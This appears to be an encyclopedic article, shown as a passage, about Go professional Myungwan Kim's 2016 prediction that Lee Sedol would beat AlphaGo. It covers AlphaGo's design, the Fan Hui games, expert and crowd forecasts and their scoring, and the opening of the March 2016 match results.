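# Myungwan Kim's 2016 forecast that Lee Sedol would beat AlphaGo

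## What Kim predicted, and about which match

In late January 2016 Myungwan Kim, a Korean professional Go player who lives in Los Angeles, predicted that the computer program AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol in their coming match unless it improved greatly by March. Google DeepMind, a British artificial intelligence company, had developed AlphaGo, and Lee had been the world's top player for much of the previous ten years. Kim based his view on five games that AlphaGo had won in October 2015 against Fan Hui, the European champion. The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won 4–1, reaching the milestone "a decade earlier than many predicted", according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Edges Lee Sedol in Game 5 to Win Google DeepMind Challenge* (2016).

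DeepMind kept developing the program between the two matches, so Lee faced a later version than the one Kim had studied. The version that beat Fan later became known as AlphaGo Fan, and the one that beat Lee as AlphaGo Lee.

### The game and its vocabulary

Physics World describes Go as a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines, each trying to gain an advantage by surrounding the other's stones. Stones don't move once placed. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives points in compensation. A player who sees no way to recover usually resigns.

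Professional ranks run from 1 dan up to 9 dan. Fan held 2 dan, while Kim and Lee both held 9 dan. Professionals keep the rank they have earned, so 9-dan players can differ widely in strength and results. The weaker player in a game can take a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start. Handicaps also give a rough measure of computer programs' strength. Before AlphaGo, top professionals could give the best programs three stones and still win, according to *AlphaGo*, a set of course notes from the University of Alberta.

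Strong players use a few more terms when discussing AlphaGo's games. A player keeps *sente*, the initiative, by making a move that the opponent has to answer. A move that the opponent can ignore ends in *gote*, and the opponent gains the initiative. *Aji*, literally "taste", means the possibilities left in a position. For example, a stone that looks dead may still help an attack forty moves later. A *ko* is a shape in which the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. The rules forbid immediate recapture, so a player who wants the stone back must first make a threat elsewhere, big enough that the opponent will answer it. *Reading* means working out sequences of moves in one's head before playing them.

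### How the October version chose a move

A Go player has roughly 250 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, giving roughly 10^360 lines of play. No computer can check them all, so DeepMind combined a search through future moves with two kinds of neural network, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the function gives the right outputs.

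The policy network proposes moves by estimating, for each available point in a position, the probability that a strong human would play there. DeepMind trained it on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server. On positions kept out of training, the move it rated most probable matched the human's 57% of the time. DeepMind then trained a copy of the network by having it play other copies, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The resulting network won about 80% of its games against the original.

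The value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning, without proposing a move. When DeepMind trained it on the 160,000 human games, it memorized their results and gave poor estimates for new positions, because positions from the same game are similar and share one result. DeepMind therefore had the program play 30 million games against itself and used one position from each.

The tree search puts the networks to work. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows a line of play into the future, choosing at each step the move *a* with the highest value of

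Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the lines that the program has already explored through move a, P(a) is the move's probability from the policy network, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus u shrinks with every visit. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.40 and another 0.05. After nine visits to the first move, its bonus is proportional to 0.40/10, or 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 for the untried second move. The search then tries the second move, unless the first has had better results.

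At the end of each line, the program evaluates the position by giving equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. A much cruder move-picker chooses the moves in the playout, taking 2 microseconds per move compared with the policy network's 3 milliseconds. The program then uses the combined evaluation to update the averages back up the line. When the thinking time is over, it plays the move the search has visited most often.

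DeepMind gave the networks some facts about each position, such as how many empty points adjoin a group, but wrote no rules for sente or aji. Any ability AlphaGo had to handle them came from its training and search. Both optimized for the chance of winning, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by thirty.

### The October match

AlphaGo and Fan played at DeepMind's offices in London from 5 to 9 October 2015, one formal game a day. Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed, according to the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). The players used an ordinary wooden board, and Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and strong amateur, placed AlphaGo's stones. AlphaGo ran on a network of machines with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It won all five games, the first by 2.5 points and the rest by resignation.

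Each side had an hour for a formal game, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. The two also played five informal games with only the overtime periods. AlphaGo won three of these and Fan won two, which were the program's only losses that October. The Go press printed the five formal games, and professionals studied them.

The public did not learn of this until 27 January 2016, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. That day the American Go E-Journal posted all five formal games, which were by then almost sixteen weeks old. It also reported that DeepMind had challenged Lee to a million-dollar match in March, six weeks later.

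In a public thread on a Go forum, *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*, the British amateur Charles Matthews, who had spoken to DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis that week, wrote that "AlphaGo is being trained as we speak". Another member wrote that in December he had given DeepMind the Go4Go collection, a library of professional games. Nobody outside the company could say how much stronger any of this had made the program.

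The March match also had longer time limits. Each player had two hours and three one-minute overtime periods, according to the terms members of the same forum posted in *Lee Sedol vs Alpha go* (2016). Neither side took a handicap.

### Kim's part in the coverage

Kim was an independent commentator with no role in DeepMind's broadcast. He lived and taught in Los Angeles, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Myungwan Kim 9P plans live AlphaGo-Lee Sedol commentary Friday night* (2016), and commented on the video channel of the American Go Association, which publishes the E-Journal. DeepMind's official English commentators in Seoul were Michael Redmond, also a 9-dan professional, and Chris Garlock, the E-Journal's managing editor. The association's programme ran alongside theirs and was aimed at stronger players. Its host, Andrew Jackson, told the E-Journal in *AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Match Draws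 Global News Coverage* (2016) that he and Kim wanted "to go deep on the variations and complexities".

Kim did not appear on every one of these broadcasts. For the third game of the March match, the E-Journal announced Cho Hyeyeon, also 9 dan, as Jackson's partner, and a club in San Diego reported watching the two of them. Kim was due to speak that evening to a live audience at the Korean Cultural Center of Los Angeles. The E-Journal listed him with Jackson again for the fifth game. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) credits the association's commentaries to Kim and Jackson without mentioning the change, so readers could easily mistake Cho's remarks on the third game for Kim's.

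### The forecast in his own words

Kim's earliest statement on record dates from 28 January, the day after the news broke. "I was shocked at how Alphago played", he told the E-Journal in *Myungwan Kim 9P to Analyze Fan Hui-AlphaGo games this Friday* (2016). "It played like a human professional." He said he was sad that the program "might beat me", but added, "I don't think it can beat Lee Sedol", and promised to give his reasons in a video review.

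This was high praise from a 9-dan player. Until that week, the best programs had needed a handicap of several stones against a top professional, but Kim said he might lose to AlphaGo himself. He evidently placed it among the professionals, perhaps near his own level, and based his forecast on how much stronger he thought Lee was.

The association scheduled the review for the evening of Friday 29 January, on its YouTube and Twitch channels and on a Chinese Go site. By the next morning a forum member had posted a link to the video. On 1 February the technology news site SiliconANGLE summarized the review in *Google's AlphaGo "plays just like a human," says top ranked Go player* (2016). Speaking about Lee, Kim first praised DeepMind's team: "really my hat's off to the Google team, and I really respect them". He then predicted that AlphaGo would not beat Lee: "No offense, but it's not going to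 happen."

According to the same SiliconANGLE article, Kim judged from the games against Fan that AlphaGo could not beat Lee unless it improved significantly by March, and that it would probably need a handicap against him as it stood. The article paraphrases Kim on both points, so it is unclear exactly how strong he meant the exception for improvement to be. It also does not give the number of handicap stones. One stone would have put AlphaGo just below Lee, and three would have put it back among the older programs. Kim seems more likely to have meant a small handicap, since he had said that AlphaGo might beat him in an even game.

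Kim still admired AlphaGo's play after studying it more closely. He still found it human, with a patient style that reminded him of Japanese professionals, and he said "she doesn't know fear", citing a bold choice in the last game. A user of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, working from a written synopsis of Kim's review, listed reading and a willingness to fight kos among the strengths Kim had named. But Kim also found faults, chiefly a poor sense of sente, and these persuaded him that Lee would win.

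Kim is not known to have given a numerical probability. "It's not going to happen" sounds like he gave AlphaGo a few per cent at most, while "I don't think it can beat Lee Sedol" would fit a chance of one in five. Without a number, his forecast can't be scored in the usual way, which penalizes a forecaster more for a wrong answer if they said 5% than if they said 40%. Kim also didn't say whether AlphaGo might win a game or two, but this doesn't affect whether he was right, because AlphaGo's 4–1 win counts as beating Lee however his forecast is read.

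The exception is harder to interpret. Taken literally, Kim said that AlphaGo would lose unless it became much stronger, so a win by a much stronger AlphaGo would not contradict him. But he also said flatly that it was not going to happen, which he would hardly have said if he thought a great improvement likely. The fair reading is that he judged the October version weaker than Lee and thought five months of further work would probably not close the gap. The games against Fan, all from a single week, gave him very little evidence for the second judgement.

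## What the October games could show

Kim judged the October version weaker than Lee because of faults he saw in the five formal games. The fullest written list of those faults comes from a Good Judgment Open user, who took it from a Reddit synopsis of Kim's video. News and blog reports quote a few of his remarks directly. These accounts agree on the main complaints, but most of the wording is not Kim's.

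### The faults Kim saw

According to SiliconANGLE, Kim's main complaint was that AlphaGo did not seem to understand the value of sente, and he found this clearest in the first game. Suppose one move gains six points but the opponent can ignore it, while another gains only four but forces an answer. A good player takes the four points first, because the opponent has to reply, and then takes the six. A player who takes the six first lets the opponent use the next turn to wipe out the four. Each such mistake loses few points, but a player has many chances to make one during a game.

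Forcing moves can also come too early. The opponent's answer usually makes their position more solid and destroys aji, so professionals often hold such moves back until they know which one they need. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, wrote in the British Go Journal that AlphaGo "seems to play unnecessary sentes on occasion". According to the synopsis, Kim thought that AlphaGo sometimes found very high-level moves but played them at the wrong time, which suggested to him that it did not understand them.

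He also thought AlphaGo was bad at judging what particular stones were worth. It was good at moves that gained territory directly, but it tended to miss moves that made the opponent's stones less valuable. For instance, a wall of stones facing the centre surrounds nothing yet but may enclose territory or support an attack later. One well-placed opposing stone can remove much of that value without gaining any territory immediately.

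Robert Jasiek, in *AlphaGo / Fan Hui*, found a likely example at move 87 of the second game. Jasiek, an amateur who writes books on Go theory, counted 18 white stones with influence over the centre and no black ones. He thought AlphaGo, playing Black, should have reduced White's centre at once, but it played near the top edge. In defence of the move, he suggested that AlphaGo's playouts may have shown that Black could usually exploit weaknesses in White's walls later. AlphaGo did exploit them, and won the game that way. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had no grasp of aji, whatever it was calculating.

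Kim also thought AlphaGo followed standard patterns too often. These are sequences, mostly for the corners, that give both sides a fair result when nothing else on the board interferes, but stones elsewhere can make the usual continuation wrong. AlphaGo's design offers a plausible reason for the habit. Its search took suggestions from the original policy network rather than the stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues found that the original worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. AlphaGo therefore began its search with the moves that strong KGS players usually made, and 35.4% of the KGS games were handicap games, in which normal play is somewhat different.

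Kim's broadest criticism was that AlphaGo connected distant parts of the board poorly. *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a blog post about the match, quotes him as saying that it made "5-dan mistakes" while struggling with "whole-board interconnectedness". He presumably meant an amateur 5 dan, a strong club player. Toby Manning, the referee, gave an example from the fourth game in the British Go Journal. AlphaGo, playing Black, attacked a white group and built a wall. The attack may have been good locally, but the wall was useless because White was already strong in the upper right corner. Fan could have escaped, and AlphaGo would have gained nothing from the attack.

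### The strengths he saw

The two strengths in the synopsis, reading and not fearing ko, are easier to confirm from the games than some of the faults. On the Computer-go mailing list, Aja Huang cited Kim's comments on the fourth game, in which AlphaGo had read out a capturing race at the top of the board. In a capturing race, two groups each need to capture the other to survive, so one misread move can lose the group. Silver and colleagues give another example, from one of the informal games. Fan said afterwards that he preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted to the one he had played.

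The fourth game also ended with a ko. Manning reports that Fan recognised he could not win the ko because he had fewer threats than AlphaGo, which would have threatened to kill the whole corner after winning it. Ko had troubled many earlier programs, but Lucas Baker, who worked on AlphaGo, told a member of the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0* that it was "not too hard given good search".

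### Move 60 of the third game

The clearest error that commentators found came in the third game, in which AlphaGo played White. Manning wrote in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that the opening on the right side had gone badly for AlphaGo, which had given Fan a very large corner without getting enough in return. Its remaining chance was to attack with its outside stones, and in particular to capture two black stones in the centre.

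At move 60 AlphaGo played in that corner instead. White could not live there, and Fan gained a significant amount by answering at 61. Manning, who had discussed the games with Fan and Huang, called the move "particularly crass" and one of the few times AlphaGo seemed to play a particularly bad move. A 5-dan amateur on the forum independently picked it out as an obvious mistake. The move fits Kim's complaints about aji and timing well, because AlphaGo used up whatever possibilities it had in the corner and got nothing for them.

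Charles Matthews suggested on the forum that a ko in the top right might excuse the move, since a player may sometimes sacrifice points to make a later ko threat bigger. Another possible explanation comes from Alex Irpan, who wrote about AlphaGo during the March match. When a program of this type estimates that it is losing, it may choose moves that work only if the opponent answers badly, because these look like its best remaining chance. This would explain the move but not make it any better, since Fan easily found the right answer.

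Fan still lost, so the result alone does not show how bad AlphaGo's position had been. Five moves later, Fan made what Manning called a catastrophic overplay, when either of two simpler moves should have secured the game. He then failed to make a group safe, and was so upset that he went for a walk.

### Other experts on the same games

Several professionals saw roughly the same weaknesses as Kim. *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* attributes a similar list to Younggil An, an 8-dan professional: no understanding of sente or aji, too much reliance on common patterns, and trouble with moves whose consequences come much later. But An also listed trouble with big, complicated kos, which Kim considered a strength of AlphaGo. The October games contained too few of these kos to show who was right.

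Kang Dongyoon, a 9-dan professional, disagreed with Kim more directly. He thought AlphaGo played very well but made "huge mistakes where standard procedures are necessary", whereas Kim thought it followed those procedures too faithfully. Both could be right about different positions, as the second game may show. AlphaGo chose the large avalanche, a long and complicated corner sequence. Michael Redmond said professionals now considered it favourable to White, Fan's side. AlphaGo then made a mistake within the sequence, at move 45. Manning thought Fan could have captured six stones and built an enormously strong position, but Fan missed the chance. AlphaGo had no library of corner sequences, so it could follow a dated pattern and still get a detail wrong.

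The first game divided the commentators most. One member of the mailing list recalled that Kim thought AlphaGo had made an early mistake and was behind for nearly the whole game. Darren Cook, a software developer, reported in Rémi Coulom's thread *Game Over* (2016) that a review by Antti Törmänen, a 1-dan professional, questioned two of Fan's moves and none of AlphaGo's. Jasiek also blamed Fan, for playing a forcing move too early. He thought the move was worth about four points and AlphaGo's answer was worth more, because it faced the open centre. If Jasiek was right, it was Fan who misused sente in the game where Kim thought AlphaGo had handled it worst.

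Estimates of AlphaGo's overall level varied just as much. According to a comment that Cook passed on to the mailing list, Mi Yuting, a world champion, put it at about the level of a strong amateur on the way to becoming a professional. Li Jie, a former member of China's national team, put it at professional level and considered one of its games almost perfect. Diamond saw no obvious weaknesses apart from the unnecessary forcing moves, and when he first played through the games, he could not tell which side was the computer.

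### The 13-point argument

The blog post linked Kim's complaint about the whole board to an argument that it attributed to Coulom. He had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, and had taught Huang. His argument concerns the policy network, which consists of layers stacked on top of each other. Each layer calculates new values for every point on the board, using only a small square of values around that point in the layer below. A 5×5 square reaches two points in each direction, and a 3×3 square reaches one. Coulom counted one 5×5 layer and eleven 3×3 layers, and the reach adds up from layer to layer:

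2 + (11 × 1) = 13.

A stone more than 13 lines from a move therefore could not affect the network's score for that move. The layer sizes reported by Silver and colleagues confirm this limit. The first layer uses 5×5 squares and layers 2 to 12 use 3×3 squares, while the final layer covers one point at a time and adds no reach.

This matters less on a board with only 19 lines. For a move on the fourth line from the left edge, where many opening moves go, the network covers everything except the two lines furthest to the right. For any move in the central 9×9 area, it covers the entire board. Distant stones may still have had little effect in practice, because their influence could reach the move only by taking the longest possible step at every layer.

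DeepMind also gave the network some long-distance information directly. In a *ladder*, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move, and a single stone in the far corner can decide whether the group escapes. For each point, the program calculated whether a move there would capture or escape in a ladder and passed the result to the network as input, so the network did not have to work this out from the stones in the far corner.

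The other parts of AlphaGo had no 13-point limit. The value network contained a layer of 256 units that each took input from the whole board, and every playout ended with a count of the whole board. Search could use both to correct the policy network. Suppose a distant stone makes an unusual move the best one, but the policy network gives that move a probability of only 0.001 and the usual move 0.40. If the exploration bonus alone decided, the search would try the unusual move after 400 visits to the usual one, when 0.40/401 falls just below 0.001. At about 1,000 playouts a second on each processor thread, 400 visits would not take long. Good results would then bring the search back to the unusual move.

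This correction works best for the move AlphaGo is about to play. Several moves ahead, each option gets far fewer visits, so the search could easily miss a good reply that the policy network had overlooked. Coulom's figure was right for the policy network and may explain some of the mistakes Kim saw, but it did not show that AlphaGo as a whole could not take distant stones into account.

### From five games to a level of strength

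The October match set a lower limit on AlphaGo's strength but no upper limit. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game would win five in a row about once in twenty attempts (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the 5–0 score is compatible with a program slightly stronger than Fan or one far stronger than Lee. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on four of the games, wrote that AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan but that she "couldn't tell by how much".

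Kim had to look for AlphaGo's weaknesses in games it had won. Fan won informal games on the first and last days, but DeepMind had not released them when Kim made his review. Hideki Kato, another member of the mailing list, complained that the games AlphaGo lost would be much more informative.

Fan may also have made the games too easy for AlphaGo. Petr Baudiš, co-author of the Go program Pachi, saw no complicated fights in them and suspected that AlphaGo would collapse in one, as earlier programs did. Huang replied that AlphaGo beat Crazy Stone and Zen nearly every time and did well even when giving them a four-stone handicap, which suggested much better tactics. Baudiš was not convinced, because those programs were bad at the same kinds of fight and would not expose a weakness there. Without hard fights, though, the games could not show whether AlphaGo was weak or strong in them.

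However, Kim had more evidence than the five results. The games contain about 1,000 moves, half of them AlphaGo's, and a 9-dan professional can judge many of those moves separately. But professionals often judge a move by the points it gains or loses, while AlphaGo chose moves by their chance of winning.

Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and can choose between a safe move with a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points and an ambitious move with an 80% chance of winning by about 20 points. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the safe move has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the ambitious one 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so AlphaGo chooses the safe move. A commentator counting territory sees it give up more than 18 points, but it has cut its risk of losing from 20% to 1%. Irpan discussed a similar example after the second game in March.

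Some of the slack moves in October were probably of this kind. Manning and Diamond both noticed that AlphaGo played quietly unless it was behind, as a program that maximises its chance of winning might well do. Kim's description of its play as gentle and slow is consistent with this. Because of this habit, a narrow win by AlphaGo is poor evidence that its opponent was close to it in strength.

But being ahead can't explain the mistakes AlphaGo made when it wasn't. It was in a bad position before move 60 of the third game and, if Kim was right about the first game, it was behind for most of that one too. Move 45 of the second game let Fan capture six stones, which was a large loss. AlphaGo's percentages were also only its own estimates. If it gave a move a 99% chance of winning when the true chance was 70%, the move could be a real mistake even though it looked safe. A stronger program could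 have tested this by comparing the chances of winning before and after each disputed move, but Kim had no such program in January 2016.

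## What professionals, amateurs and forecasters expected

Most strong Go players who made a prediction before the match picked Lee Sedol, as Kim did. Nearly all professionals agreed that the October version of AlphaGo would have lost to Lee, but they were less sure about the March version, because its strength depended on improvements that nobody outside DeepMind had seen.

On 6 March, three days before the first game, the American Go E-Journal reported a consensus among professionals that Fan's defeat in October was a great advance for computer Go. They also thought that the version of AlphaGo that beat him would have lost to a top professional.

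### Lee Sedol and other professionals

Lee shared that view. On 22 February he predicted that he would win the March match 5–0 or 4–1, as the journalist Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*. He said AlphaGo's play in October was slightly below his own and that it had not had enough time to improve. He thought the result would be "really hard to guess" in a year or two. The American Go E-Journal's *Man vs. Machine* (2016) quoted him the same day as confident of winning, "at least this time".

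A slight advantage would not usually produce such a score. With a 60% chance of winning each game, Lee would win the match about 68% of the time, but he would win 5–0 or 4–1 only about 34% of the time:

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 0.34.

He would need about a 69% chance of winning each game for one of those two scores to be more likely than not. He may have thought the gap was wider than "slightly" suggests, or he may have been talking confidently before a big match.

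By the eve of the match, Lee sounded more cautious. He told the BBC that he could normally sense an opponent's breathing and energy, but couldn't do so with a machine. Yet after the first game, according to the E-Journal, he said, "I never imagined that I would lose."

Three other 9-dan professionals, Lee Changho, Ke Jie and Kang Dongyoon, also picked Lee Sedol, according to *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol*. The blog published their quotations in April, after the match, without naming an original report, so their wording is less certain than that of Lee Sedol's prediction. When AlphaGo led 2–0, Asia Pacific Memo also reported that Ke, then the world's top-ranked player, had predicted a human win by 5–0 or 4–1.

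Kang expected a closer match, in which AlphaGo would win some games but lose overall. He disagreed with people who said Lee Sedol had been handed a million dollars, and said he would have feared the result himself. Lee Changho reasonably inferred from the challenge that DeepMind thought AlphaGo had a chance, but he still expected Lee Sedol to win "this time".

Yoo Changhyuk, head coach of the Korean national team, distinguished most clearly between AlphaGo's strength in October and its progress since. The same blog quotes him as saying that Lee would win easily if AlphaGo was still at about its October level, but that he did not know how much it had improved. Kim's view, as SiliconANGLE paraphrased it, was similar, but Kim added that AlphaGo would not win.

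Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, was unusual among the professionals in giving a probability. On the day the news broke, she told *Nature* that each side had a 50% chance, in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. When she first heard about the challenge, she assumed that the challengers did not know how strong Lee Sedol was. After hearing more about AlphaGo, she concluded that "it was I who had no idea how strong the computer was".

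### Computer scientists

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who had designed Chinook, the program that solved draughts in 2007, told *Nature* that he would bet on Lee. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy that had learned very quickly but lacked experience, which had counted for a lot in chess and draughts. He also noted that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue began regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 but did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. He thought AlphaGo might need only another year or two.

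The argument about experience is weaker for a program that had played 30 million games against itself, although none was against someone like Lee. Schaeffer's comparison with chess was reasonable, but it relied on only one earlier case. An AI researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) was more optimistic, thinking it "quite likely that superhuman Go play is within reach", but did not say whether it would come by March.

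DeepMind's David Silver told *Nature* that the team would be "very disappointed" to lose. But he had not bet on the match, and he expected humans to have tricks that DeepMind could not train against.

Some of the people closest to the October match had already underestimated AlphaGo. Fan told *Nature* that he had expected to win, and Toby Manning, the referee, had also expected Fan to win. Manning said Go players had thought professional-level programs were about ten years away. These misjudgments were a reason to give less weight to Go players' confidence about the March match, although players who had studied the five October games knew much more about AlphaGo than Fan and Manning had before those games.

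### Polls of Go players

Amateurs also favoured Lee. A poll on the Go forum Life in 19x19, in the thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, now shows 113 votes. Of these, 80 (71%) are for Lee, with 29 for a 5–0 win, 35 for 4–1 and 16 for 3–2. AlphaGo has 23 votes, including 12 for the actual score of 4–1, and the other ten are for "too close to call".

Some of the votes for AlphaGo probably came after the result. On 15 March, the day of the last game, a 4-dan amateur posting as Uberdude (2016) congratulated the seven people who had correctly predicted 4–1. The tally now shows five more votes for that score. In April 2017, another member copied the percentages into pookpooi's *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (2017), and 4–1 to AlphaGo then had 10%. It now has 11%, so the count was still changing more than a year after the match. Without the five extra votes, Lee's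 share would be 80 of 108, or 74%.

Other polls gave similar results. On the evening before the match, about 75–85% of voters in nearly all of them expected Lee to win, according to *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol*. The blog also reports similar predictions in a Dutch prize contest with 106 entrants, including some of Europe's strongest amateurs.

The vote shares don't measure how likely voters thought Lee was to win. If every voter had given him a 55% chance, he would have received every vote. Some voters were much less sure than the totals suggest. Uberdude recalled expecting Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, but with "a big uncertainty" because he did not know how much AlphaGo had improved. Another member said in pookpooi's thread that he chose "too close to call" because the poll had no option for having too little information.

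Andrew Okun, president of the American Go Association, also thought players had been less certain than they sounded. In the Los Angeles Times article *The King of Go meets his match in a computer*, he said people had guessed that AlphaGo had a good chance but hoped Lee would win. AlphaGo was already leading 2–0 when he said this, so hindsight may have influenced his account.

### The crowd forecasts

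People on general forecasting sites, by contrast, favored AlphaGo. These sites combine participants' probability estimates into one crowd forecast, which changes as participants update their estimates. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the crowd on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning the match, and the crowd on Metaculus gave it 64%. Both figures come from a reader who looked up the sites' records years later and found that the forecasts had been fairly stable since early February.

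Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a much higher final forecast of 98%. But the question closed at 01:00 UTC on 12 March (10 a.m. in Seoul), three hours before the third game's scheduled start (The Korea Times, 2016). AlphaGo already led 2–0 and needed one win from the remaining three games, so the 98% is weak evidence of what the crowd had expected before the match.

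The question attracted 571 forecasters. At least some of them could have known Kim's view, since a user had posted the synopsis of his review on the site. The crowd gave AlphaGo only a 65% chance of winning.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a common way to measure the accuracy of a probability forecast. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. AlphaGo won, so a forecast of 65% scores (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12. Hajin Lee's 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast of 20% would score 0.64.

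Some tournaments add the squared errors for both answers, which doubles these numbers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* uses this version. In its example, someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, which would rank roughly in the middle of that project's tournament. The simple formula gives the same person 0.16.

One match is too little evidence to show that 20% was an unreasonable estimate, because a forecaster who gives events a 20% chance should expect one in five of them to happen. If Lee had won, the 65% forecast would have scored 0.42 and the 20% forecast only 0.04.

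Kim didn't give a probability, so his score depends heavily on what he meant. It would be 0.96 if he meant that AlphaGo had a 2% chance of winning, and 0.64 if he meant 20%. Most of the other professionals didn't give probabilities either.

### The disputed 20%

Superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments, gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky recalled that he had not disagreed with the estimate. He was arguing later about how predictable AlphaGo's win had been, and used it as an example of AI progress that had surprised even good forecasters.

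A reader replied that the claim was false, citing the crowd figures of 65% and 64%. If forecasters had already favoured AlphaGo, its win was weaker evidence that AI progress comes as a surprise, and it was some reason to trust forecasters over Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky answered that the sites' crowds included everyone, while he remembered the superforecasters being at around 20%. He linked to a comment by one of them as an example, though he was not certain he had read it at the time. He also said he had bet his own money on the match and advised others to do so, and would be surprised if his memory was that bad.

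Both accounts can be true. If a fifth of a crowd said 20% and the rest averaged 76%, the overall average would be about 65%. The reader later noted that a relatively large group on Metaculus had chosen 20%, but that more than 80% of forecasters had chosen a higher number. Nobody in the exchange produced a combined forecast for superforecasters alone, and one person's comment is no substitute for one, so the crowd figures are much better supported than Yudkowsky's.

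Others thought the date mattered less than Yudkowsky's critics supposed. Forecasts about computer Go had risen sharply when the Fan Hui result came out, by one account from about 20% to 90%. On this view, forecasters had been surprised in January instead of March. The reader objected that the earlier question covered only 2016. Someone could expect a breakthrough soon and still reasonably give it a low chance of happening in a given year.

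### Why forecasters may have favoured AlphaGo

Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy and forecasting, published his reasoning on 28 February, whereas the crowd figures come without reasons. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) argued against putting much trust in experts' gut feelings about computer Go, because research on forecasting had found that explicit models usually beat intuition. Brundage cited Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 had extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage counted this as only one year off.

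He then made an extrapolation of his own from DeepMind's published tests. These used Elo ratings, which turn a difference in strength into an expected share of wins. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. In the tests, extra hardware had raised AlphaGo from about 2200 to well over 3000, with 2 seconds of thinking time per move. Brundage extended the trend to the equivalent of 5 minutes per move and reached about 3500, roughly Lee's level, without assuming any improvement in the program itself.

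This calculation favored AlphaGo. Two hours for 75 moves, about half the moves in a typical game, is little more than a minute and a half per move. AlphaGo also had an hour per game in October, far more than 2 seconds per move, so the games Kim studied should already have reflected much of the gain from longer thinking time. Brundage also assumed that extra hardware would keep helping as much as before, though he acknowledged that it might not. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said that spreading the search over more machines had "diminishing returns", according to *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol*.

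Brundage's other evidence was better. Hassabis had said that DeepMind was working to improve AlphaGo in every way, and the company had hired Fan to help. Hassabis also seemed confident, and he could see how the current version did against the October one. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning. On 1 March he put the probability at 65%, the same estimate that Good Judgment Open's crowd gave a week later.

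Brundage also gave a 90% chance that the winner would win 5–0 or 4–1. Between two equal players, that happens only 37.5% of the time, so he was unsure which side was stronger but fairly sure that the gap was large. This fits his essay's point that human players may occupy only a small band of possible skill levels. A quickly improving program would not stay close to Lee's level for long, so by March it would probably be either clearly below him or clearly above him.

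The professionals who were confident about March may have given too little weight to how much AlphaGo could improve after October. A 9-dan player rarely becomes much stronger in five months, and Lee Sedol seems to have judged AlphaGo's prospects similarly. But according to *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol*, Hassabis said that training a new version took four to six weeks. That left time for three to five new versions between the matches. The forecasters could not judge the October games as well as Kim could, but they may have paid more attention to how fast the program could change.

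General forecasters have not always been more accurate than experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated it, superforecasters by more.

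## What the match and later measurements showed

The five games in Seoul showed how the March version played, so they are a second check on the faults Kim had found in October. All five ended in resignation.

| Game | Date (2016) | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | White | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | Black | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | White | AlphaGo | 176 |
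| 4 | 13 March | Black | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | White | AlphaGo | 280 |

### Fighting and the opening

In January, Kim said that AlphaGo had played "very gently", with "no fighting", as SiliconANGLE reported. But in the first game against Lee in March, AlphaGo started a fight early and played much more aggressively than it had against Fan, according to the British Go Association. Michael Redmond made the same comparison to reporters during the game, as Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* describes. Lee's style may partly explain the change, since he likes to start fights himself.

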